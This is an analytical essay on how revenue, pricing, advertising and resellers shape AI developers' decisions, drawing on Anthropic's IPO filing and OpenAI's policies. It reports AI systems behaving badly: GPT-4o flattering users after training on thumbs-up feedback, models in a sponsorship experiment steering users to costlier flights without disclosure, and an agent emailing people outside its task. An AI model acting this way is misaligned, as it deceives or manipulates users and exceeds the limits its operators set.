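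Anthropic's accounts illustrate how customers help fund a developer's work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. It has therefore used only about $10 billion of their money, and customers have evidently paid for much of the rest of its spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion, or about 60% of its revenue, on computing power for model research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). It spent over $3 billion more on marketing, so revenue from customers also helps pay to attract new ones.

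The second step depends on what managers expect each option to earn. If better debugging led the invented developer's ten coding firms to spend 10% more, it would bring in an extra $5,000 a month. If better answers about health doubled the number of subscribers from 90 to 180, they would bring in an extra $1,800. A manager who compares only revenue will choose debugging, although the health project would help more people.

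Testing then reinforces the choice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test each candidate ChatGPT model on sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and treat the scores as a proxy for its usefulness. If a model got worse at something these questions don't cover, the scores would not show it.

Any of these steps can fail. Investors may pay for work that no customer wants yet, or managers may forgo income. A general-purpose model also makes the choice less stark, because training that improves its reasoning about code may improve its reasoning about medicine too.

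### Two theories of outside influence

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out resource dependence theory. The theory is that outsiders gain influence over an organisation by supplying something it needs, and gain more if the organisation cannot easily get it elsewhere. One of the book's case studies covers American defence contractors, which depend on the government for orders.

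The theory predicts that Anthropic will pay more attention to the five customers that provide about a quarter of its revenue than to thousands of small ones. But a large customer that has built its products on Claude also depends on Anthropic, which reduces the customer's influence. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, but this offers little protection from customer pressure because customers can stop paying regardless of who controls the votes.

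*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) describes the theory as arguably the most comprehensive of the rival theories of its time about organisations and their surroundings. This breadth is also a weakness, because it makes the theory hard to contradict. Money, computer chips, skilled staff and government approval are all resources, and someone looking back can explain almost any decision as a response to the need for one of them. It would still count against the theory if developers treated a customer's demands the same way however much they depended on that customer.

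The second theory describes what happens inside the firm. In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied makers of computer disk drives. They found that established firms could develop difficult new technologies when their customers wanted them, but failed with simpler ones that were at first useful only in new markets. Managers backed projects for products that powerful customers would buy. Projects without customers, Christensen and Bower wrote, "languish for lack of impetus and resources".

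Seagate is the best-known example of customers steering a company away from a new product. In the mid-1980s its engineers built prototypes of a smaller disk drive, but its main customers, desktop computer makers, wanted more storage instead, so managers shelved the project. A new company, Conner Peripherals, then built a large business selling small drives to makers of portable computers. In an article for managers, Bower and Christensen (1995) wrote that customers "wield extraordinary power in directing a company's investments", and that people expect a well-managed company to work this way.

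The theory predicts that AI developers will do plenty of ambitious research on whatever large customers already buy and neglect uses that have no buyers yet. Heavy spending over several years on a project without customers would be evidence against it. Anthropic's $9.7 billion in spending is not such evidence, because customers are already waiting for the next Claude.

Christensen's broader theory of disruptive innovation, which grew out of this work, is well known but less well tested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* cites commentators who note that people rarely question its predictive power. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, Danneels examines whether the theory implies that firms should be wary of listening to customers. The disk-drive findings are a good reason to look for customer pull at AI companies, but they don't show that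 it happens there.

### Why do developers prioritise coding?

Programming probably brings in much of Anthropic's revenue, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the company's growth to business demand for Claude's coding abilities. This is consistent with paying customers influencing what Anthropic builds, but an AI developer also has reason to want good coding models for its own researchers, who write software.

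Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, since a short program can matter more than a long one. Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, gives a broader figure, reporting that Claude was handling 26% of the company's model research and development.

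Anthropic describes a possible later stage, "closing the loop", in which Claude could build and train its own successors. As Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there.

It is hard to tell whether the customers or the research goal came first. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Customers started using coding agents over much the same period, so the timing does not settle the question. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, long before this revenue existed, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, but his argument does not explain why a company decided to spend billions on the idea in a particular year.

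If either motive alone would have led Anthropic to prioritize coding, then that priority is not an example of commercial pull, because Anthropic would have done so without the commercial motive. Revenue would still matter because it pays for computing power, which would let the company pursue the goal faster.

We could learn more from abilities that serve only one of the motives. A bank may want a model that can cheaply maintain a 30-year-old payroll system, but that ability does little for AI research. Few banks would pay for a model that can choose which of ten experiments to run next, though a research team may want one. If Anthropic had put a large share of its training into choosing experiments before customers showed any interest, that would suggest it was putting research first. Records of how the company divided its computing power between such projects, and when, would be the best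 evidence.

Even then, the research goal would still have a commercial motive, since a developer that speeds up its research can expect to sell better models than its rivals. *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors that the business could suffer if Anthropic fails to keep producing the leading models. This is weak evidence about the company's motives, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But it shows that Anthropic presents better models to investors as a commercial necessity as well as a scientific aim.

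The choice of coding may also have lasting effects. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that a flaw in current models could pass into later ones "built using those systems" and compound in ways that are hard to detect. If customers' demands led a developer to overlook such a flaw, later models might be affected too.

### Why did OpenAI and Google relax their military rules?

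A developer can change what it permits by editing a policy, which costs far less than training a model. OpenAI's usage policy had banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the words about the military but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons or to injure people.

OpenAI said it changed the wording because it wanted rules that were simpler and easier to apply, and because it believed that some national security work fitted its mission. For example, it said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used open-source software, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

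This explanation gives part of the cause. OpenAI wanted to serve a kind of user that its policy seemed to exclude, and it already had a military agency as a partner, but it did not say that it wanted the money. It later made larger deals. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. These deals are consistent with OpenAI having changed its rules to win such customers, but also with the reasons it gave. The contract's maximum value was about 2% of the $10 billion run-rate revenue that OpenAI reported the same month.

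Google had made a stronger promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In a published set of AI principles, it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The withdrawal is consistent with Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, because Google also depended on skilled staff who could leave. A simpler theory, in which a company always follows the largest available payment, explains it poorly.

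In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law, a looser commitment than a list of banned uses.

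This reason could be sincere. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed many people's views of defence work, and Chinese AI had improved quickly. But the reason would also be convenient for a company that wanted more government business. Google had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon since at least 2022 under a contract it shared with three rivals, and five months after the change it won its own AI contract worth up to $200 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, more than a thousand times that amount. Direct income from the Pentagon therefore probably does not explain the change by itself, unless Google expected much larger contracts to follow.

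Meta let anyone download its Llama models for free. Its licence terms also banned military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Since a developer that collected no fee relaxed the same kind of rule within the same 13 months, fees are probably not the whole reason. All three companies faced the same political climate and foreign competition. Meta may still have hoped for some indirect gain, such as goodwill in Washington, so the comparison is evidence only against the narrowest version of commercial pull, in which developers change their rules to collect payment for the newly permitted use.

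The government can also influence developers by regulating them and by controlling their access to other business. That influence became more visible in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over the company's restrictions. Axios reports that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms Anthropic had refused. They may have learned from the blacklisting what would happen if they refused, but it came too late to explain the changes of 2024 and 2025.

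Google and OpenAI now set their limits on military customers largely by negotiation. Google's agreement with the Pentagon covers "any lawful government purpose", which on its face includes legal weapons and surveillance work that Google once ruled out. OpenAI can grant exceptions to its published rules, so those rules do not settle what a military customer may do.

### How did ChatGPT come to flatter its users?

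In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, staff first train a ChatGPT model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, "reward signals" score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers.

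An extra signal can change the result. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 points on the original signals and 6 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9.

| Weight on users' clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

If user feedback carries 30% of the weight in training, the honest answer still scores higher, but at 60% training starts to favour flattery, even though the original signals still judge answers the same way. These percentages are illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish its real weights. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed.

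Users' approval also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The evidence that user approval changed the model's behaviour is much better than the evidence about military rules, because OpenAI described the mechanism and admitted the mistake. But its account does not mention revenue. People on ChatGPT's free plan can also give a thumbs-up, which brings in no money. The documented cause is what users liked, which matches what paying customers wanted only if free and paying users liked the same things.

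OpenAI has a commercial interest in pleasing people, since a satisfied user is more likely to stay and perhaps subscribe. The company also looks at usage patterns when it tests an update on a small group. To show that money drove the decision, however, we would need evidence such as a subscription forecast that managers discussed before the release, or signs that OpenAI gave more weight to feedback from subscribers.

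The quick withdrawal shows that OpenAI was willing to act against its own measures of user approval. It may have done so for users' welfare, or because the model was attracting ridicule that could have harmed the business. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its training to steer the model away from sycophancy and give users more control, since a single default personality could not suit 500 million people a week. It later promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release even when users' ratings are good.

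The harm from this kind of pull depends on how people use the model. A programmer who gets pleasing but faulty code will often find out when the program fails. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine may get no such correction, and may give a thumbs-up to the most damaging answer. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that harmed people by agreeing with them.

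## How does the way AI is priced favour some uses over others?

AI companies mostly make money by charging by the token, by flat subscription or by completed task, or by selling advertising. The same request can be profitable under one method and lose money under another, so the method a company chooses affects which uses it wants more of.

Suppose a model can do a task in 10,000 tokens, or in 50,000 if it explores more before answering. Computing power costs the seller $4 per million tokens. A seller who charges by the token gets $10 per million, and one who charges by the task gets $0.99 per task. A subscriber has already paid, so one more task brings in nothing. If an advertiser pays $3 per click and one answer in 50 leads to a click, each answer brings in $0.06 on average.

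| Way of charging | Margin, 10,000 tokens | Margin, 50,000 tokens | What raises profit | Uses it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $0.06 | $0.30 | More tokens | Coding; agents that run all day |
| Flat subscription | −$0.04 | −$0.20 | Subscribers who stay but ask little | Short, occasional questions |
| Per completed task | $0.95 | $0.79 | More tasks counted as complete | Short, routine jobs with a clear end |
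| Advertising | $0.02 | −$0.14 | More views or clicks | Questions close to a purchase |

### Tokens and subscriptions

A seller who charges by the token earns five times as much from the longer version of the task, even if the result is no better. This tempts the seller to let the model write more, read more files or try more steps than the job needs. Customers find this hard to detect because the bill doesn't show how little the task could have cost.

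A flat fee reverses the incentive. At these costs, a $20 subscription covers 500 short tasks a month or 100 long ones, and the seller loses money on any beyond that. In January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than the company had expected. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers after some ran Claude Code 24 hours a day. The company said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models.

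Besides setting limits, a seller can move subscribers to a cheaper model or train the model to give shorter answers, which subscribers may not notice. But a flat fee suits people with short questions. Someone worried about a rash can ask a follow-up without paying more, and the seller can answer it for a few cents.

### What counts as completed?

Charging by the completed task is most common in customer service, where a conversation has a fairly clear end. In 2025 Intercom charged $0.99 each time its agent, Fin, resolved a customer's question, and Zendesk charged $1.50 to $2 for a similar service. Salesforce launched its agent in 2024 at $2 per conversation, resolved or not, and later offered to charge $0.10 per action instead. Charging per action is closer to charging by the token, since Salesforce earns more when its agent takes more steps.

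A seller paid by result bears the cost of failure. If its agent completes only half of the 50,000-token tasks, the seller earns about $0.50 per attempt but still spends $0.20, so its average margin falls from $0.79 to about $0.30. This gives the seller a reason to make the agent efficient and reliable, as the buyer wants. The seller also has a reason to take the easy questions, such as when a parcel will arrive, and pass the difficult ones to the buyer's staff.

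The greater temptation is to count resolutions generously. Intercom counted a question as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, even though some customers who leave have given up.

Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop whose AI agent is priced at $0.99 per resolved case. Of these, 500 confirm that the agent helped them, 200 leave without replying, and the rest ask for a human. If only confirmed cases count as resolved, the seller earns $495. If silence counts too, it earns $693, or 40% more, for the same work. Counting only confirmed cases would be unfair to the seller, because many satisfied people never reply. A buyer could estimate how many of the 200 were helped by calling back a random sample of them.

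### Do customers react to the price?

Sellers are less able to act on any of these temptations if customers leave when their bills rise. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the price and use of models on OpenRouter and found almost no relationship. Models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. If the same held for a single model, cutting its price by 10% would reduce the developer's revenue from it by more than 9%.

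But the comparison is between different models, and does not show how use changed when one model's price changed. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which would hide customers' sensitivity to price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about one and a half times as much. They were probably paying for quality, and many might have switched if an equally good model had been cheaper. The researchers expect customers to become more sensitive to price as models become closer in quality.

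In the same data, the median price customers paid across categories was $0.73 per million tokens, after discounts for repeated text. Programming cost about that much, and role-play, the largest use of open-weight models, was cheap. Health, finance and academic work cost more per token but had much lower volumes. A token of medical advice therefore brought in more than a token of code on OpenRouter, although the heavy use of expensive models in Claude Code would suggest the opposite.

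By mid-2026 many companies were complaining about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If the story is accurate, the client must have been one of Anthropic's largest customers, since that is about an eighth of the company's monthly revenue in the second quarter.

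Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 40% over the summer despite the complaints. In contrast, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), insiders attributed this to customers not increasing their spending. Forlini and Landymore also blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, so customers may have been reacting to quality rather than price.

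A customer who pays by the token can see what each use costs and decide to stop. Users of an advertising-funded chatbot pay nothing, so they cannot tell from a bill whether the seller's interests have begun to affect the answers.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", but said he would accept it if it were the only way to give everyone access to good services.

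By late 2025, OpenAI was preparing to introduce ads. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Altman postponed them on 2 December in a "code red" directive that told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. But on 16 January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads in the United States for adults on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The test began in February.

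OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. Its US pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, with more than 600 advertisers, according to Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August, less than 200 days after the launch, the business had tens of thousands of advertisers and $1 billion in run-rate revenue. The run rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last, because it is based on one of the busiest days of the year for online shops.

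Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. The $2 billion rate was about 4% of the company's total run-rate revenue in November, and the $3 billion rate would be about 6%. If the rate rose steadily between the reported dates and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in a little under $0.9 billion in 2026. That is about 2.5% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected, and about a third of the $2.5 billion in ad revenue that it forecast in April, according to The Daily Upside.

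### Do ads pay for free access?

OpenAI argues that advertising supports its mission by making AI available to people who cannot or will not pay. The company says ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week and allow free users "fewer usage limits".

This is a reasonable argument, and it fits the exception Altman made in 2024. But ads do not yet pay for much of that access. At the August rate, they brought in about $1 a year for each weekly user. At the $4 cost in the example above, a dollar pays for 25 short answers. Even the Cyber Monday rate would cover only 75 a year, so OpenAI's paying customers and investors must fund most free use. (The average per user who sees ads is higher, since some users pay for a plan without ads and others live where OpenAI has not introduced them.)

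In January, OpenAI wrote that its enterprise and subscription businesses were "already strong" and that it wanted several sources of revenue, so it does not describe ads as its last resort. It did need money, and Forlini cites a report that it expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Introducing ads is a clear case of commercial pull, because the only reason to add advertising to a product is to earn money from it. Whether the ads also serve the mission depends on how OpenAI uses the income. An outsider could check whether the limits on free use loosen as advertising grows.

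### The rules that separate ads from answers

OpenAI published five principles before testing ads in ChatGPT. One tied ads to its mission. In the others, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, that users could turn off personalisation, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI also said that during the test it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

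Excluding health from the advertising test costs OpenAI income, because so many people ask ChatGPT about it. It also means that OpenAI can earn advertising income directly from helping someone choose a hotel but not from helping someone understand a diagnosis. Advertising can fund answers to health questions only through income from other topics.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI sells ad space. Advertisers bid for either views or clicks, and an auction weighs each bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation, so a lower bid can win if the ad is more relevant. The runner-up sets the price the winner pays. In a typical auction of this kind, a hotel that bids $3 with a relevance score of 0.9 gets 2.7 points and beats a car maker that bids $4 with a score of 0.5 and gets 2 points. The hotel then pays about $2.22, just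 enough to stay ahead of the car maker.

OpenAI's incentives also depend on what the advertiser pays for. If it pays for views, OpenAI earns more when people ask more questions, whether or not they needed to. If it pays for clicks or purchases, a long chat that produces neither earns nothing, and OpenAI gains most when a conversation ends in a sale. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying for clicks or outcomes, which gives OpenAI less reason to keep people talking but more reason to steer them towards buying something.

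OpenAI can also change its rules. It plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In advertising, a native ad resembles the content around it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the company promised always to offer a plan without ads but did not rule out extending ads to other paid plans.

### Can sponsorship change an answer?

The rule against influence matters because models readily favour a sponsor when their instructions mention one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as a travel assistant. The operator's standing instructions name three airlines as sponsors. When a user asks for a flight to Mumbai, the model can offer a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500–700.

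Ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. In a second test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it, but the open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of cases. In about 72% of those cases, they did not make the sponsorship clear.

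Users could easily protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. The open-weight models then recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did, so the models were evidently able to compare the flights fairly. But a user has to suspect a problem before asking for the table, and many may not. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found in an experiment that people struggled to notice ads that a chatbot had worked into its answers. The ads lowered the model's scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks, so ordinary quality tests might miss them too.

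Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI places outside the answer. They show what could happen if a company told its model who the sponsors were, so users' protection depends on OpenAI's decision not to do that. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring about how people feel, but users who cannot detect a biased answer will go on trusting it, so these measures do not show whether answers changed. A better test would ask the same model the same product questions from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers favour advertisers.

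Answers can also change without any sponsor, if a developer trains its model to hold people's attention. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product whose developers did something close to this. They could not train the model directly on engagement figures, so they used data from real conversations to build other models that predicted how users would behave after a given response. They then trained the chat model to raise a score that included these predictions. The main part of the score came from a separate model of which answers people prefer, because the behavioural data were noisy.

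This shows that at least one developer has trained for engagement, but not that OpenAI does. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, though the GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can distort answers even when nobody is trying to lengthen conversations. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, predicted that leading AI companies would follow "social media's destructive playbook" in 2026 because they needed revenue. The growth of advertising fits part of that forecast, but there is too little evidence about answers to confirm the rest.

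### A duty of loyalty to users

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that users can judge a developer without waiting for better evidence that it has caused harm. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, as a trustee must for the beneficiaries of a trust. Lange argues that the developer of an assistant that people use over weeks or months is in a similar position. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, users cannot inspect its training, and they come to rely on it. For Lange, the deciding fact is that the developer invites this reliance by designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user. The other facts would not be enough alone, since employers also have power over employees without being their fiduciaries.

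One resulting duty is loyalty, which forbids the developer from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Lange compares a developer to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture that also profits the trustee. The trustee has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict of interest. Likewise, a developer breaches its duty if it lets an interest in keeping users or earning advertising income shape its assistant's answers, even if no user is worse off.

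Lange does not object to profit, and thinks a developer may train on signals that track whether users benefit. Satisfaction ratings measure this imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings mislead and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Training on measures tied to retention or revenue directly creates a conflict between the developer's interests and the user's.

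A developer should remove such a conflict if it can, as Anthropic has tried to do by keeping ads out of Claude. If it cannot, it should stop the conflict from affecting its decisions. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, recording the reason for each decision, and letting independent reviewers examine the training. If that also fails, the developer must give up the activity that creates the conflict. By this standard, OpenAI has promised roughly the right thing in its principles, but it checks its own compliance with them.

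The proposal faces serious objections. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have argued against treating online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the conflict of interest is built into the business and partly because the label could displace stronger regulation. In reply, Lange limits the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and offers it as an addition to regulation. Some legal theorists hold that fiduciary duties are only the terms the parties would have agreed to in a contract. If so, a developer might be able to disclaim them in its terms of service.

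Every way of charging creates some conflict of interest. A seller paid by the token gains from long answers, as a lawyer who bills by the hour gains from a slow case, while a seller who charges a flat fee gains from short ones. We still let lawyers charge, but only for work the client needed, and we let clients challenge the bill. Advertising is harder to control in this way, because a user who receives a biased recommendation has no bill to challenge and may never learn, for example, that a cheaper flight was available.

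## Who decides the use when another company sits between developer and user?

An insurer that wants AI to process claims may never deal with the company that trained the model. It might buy a claims product from a software firm that rents Anthropic's model through Amazon, and hire a consultancy to connect the product to its records. Each of these sellers has its own customers and prices, so the developer's incentives only partly determine how the model is used.

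The table shows a typical division of control, though contracts vary.

| Who | Chooses the task | Writes the instructions | Sees the data | Can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets outer limits only | Trains general behaviour | Traffic sent to it directly | For direct customers |
| Cloud platform | No | No | Carries the traffic, but may not read it | For its own customers |
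| Software firm | Designs the product for a task | Yes | Usually | Yes, and can switch models |
| Consultancy | Together with the client | Often | During the project | Rarely, once it has left |
| Employer | Yes | Adds its own, and sets permissions | Its own records | Yes |
| Employee or customer | Each request | Own messages only | Own conversation | Can only stop using it |

The middle rows matter most for agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that an agent's freedom to act comes from its standing instructions, its permissions and the software that runs it in a loop. An older model with permission to change a company's database can do much more by itself than an advanced model that only writes text. On this view, the integrator and the employer decide more about how an agent is used than the developer does.

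Osmond and Jego go further, arguing that an agent's purpose cannot be wider than its instructions and tools allow. Voroshilov's experiment supports this for tools but not for instructions. Even when its instructions spelled out the conditions, the agent emailed people outside its task in 4 of 15 runs under pressure. It emailed no one outside its task when Voroshilov also limited its search tool and checked each email. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has firmer control than whoever writes the instructions.

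### The cloud companies

The research firm Sacra lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as cloud platforms through which other companies can reach Claude. Anthropic earned about $7.8 billion, or 48% of its first-half revenue, through cloud marketplaces. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), citing a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained, puts the share at 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

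Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for access to customers. In 2025 the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar they took for Claude, or $351 million. They also collect customers' payments. At the end of that year customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due to come through the two companies.

Developers disagree about who the seller is in such a deal. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, explains that Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and counts the customer's full payment as revenue. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider of the models Microsoft sells, and counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. If Anthropic left out the 16 cents it passes on from each dollar of marketplace sales, the marketplaces' share of its revenue would fall from 48% to about 44%, so the accounting choice barely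 affects how much it depends on them.

Anthropic justifies its method on the grounds that it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. It is therefore claiming responsibility to customers whose requests it may never see.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. They also sell their own AI. According to 龙, Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote its models.

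EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes in Anthropic that Amazon and Google were expected to hold after its share sale. Those shares generally carry no votes, so any influence the two companies have over Anthropic must come mainly from what they supply and sell, as Pfeffer and Salancik's theory would predict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. But the cloud companies also depend on Anthropic, because mistreating it would reduce the value of their Anthropic shares and lose them their cut of the sales made through them.

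### How much of the use can a developer see?

The API data in Anthropic's Economic Index leave out everything customers send through the cloud platforms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay by use brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026. If all $7.8 billion of marketplace sales were pay-by-use, direct customers accounted for the other $5.3 billion, or about 40%. The best public data on how businesses use Claude would then cover less than half of what they spend on it.

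The estimate is rough because some marketplace customers may buy subscriptions instead. The gap matters only if direct and platform customers use Claude differently. For example, if the platforms carried 60% of all requests, and coding made up 30% of those requests but 44% of direct ones, coding's share of all requests would be about 36%.

Anthropic may know more about this traffic than it publishes. But Amazon has told Bedrock customers that model developers cannot see their prompts or the answers, which is a selling point for a bank or hospital with confidential records. Nobody then looks for misuse unless the platform does.

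A developer that insists on seeing more of how its model is used may lose business. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a difficult third quarter. This is only a commentator's list, and it also includes poor reviews of other models, but it suggests that customers care about who keeps records of their requests. Safety and revenue conflict here because some customers least want to share the records that would reveal a change of use.

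### How usage rules weaken along the chain

A developer's rules reach the end user through a series of contracts. The developer binds the platform's customer, which may be a software firm. That firm is supposed to bind its clients, and each client is supposed to bind its staff. The end user may have no contract with the developer.

Suppose a software firm builds a medical advice service on OpenAI's model. OpenAI allows this use only if a licensed professional is involved. The firm sells the service to 200 clinics, each of which promises that a nurse will check every answer. One clinic drops the check to save money. The software firm still sends OpenAI the same kind of requests, so OpenAI can't tell from them that anything has changed. The patients could notice that no nurse is involved, but they have never seen OpenAI's rules and may not know whose model the clinic uses.

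If OpenAI found out, it could ask the software firm to act, but acting directly would mean cutting off the firm, which would also stop the service at the 199 clinics that kept their promise. To block only the clinic that broke its promise, OpenAI would need the firm to identify each clinic in its requests.

Clients may not know that the developer's rules exist. Rework, a software company with a blog on AI purchasing, points out that firms using Salesforce's AI features may rely on Claude without thinking of themselves as Anthropic's customers. Rework overstates the point, since Salesforce also offers other developers' models. But the availability of other models adds to the problem, because a software firm can change which developer's rules apply to its clients by switching models.

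Commercial terms make it easier for customers to leave a developer than for the developer to drop them. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and it must pay much of that even if its customers use little. It has begun to offer discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone.

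Anthropic can still cut off a customer that breaks its rules, but these commitments make doing so more expensive, especially when the customer is a software firm with many clients of its own. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

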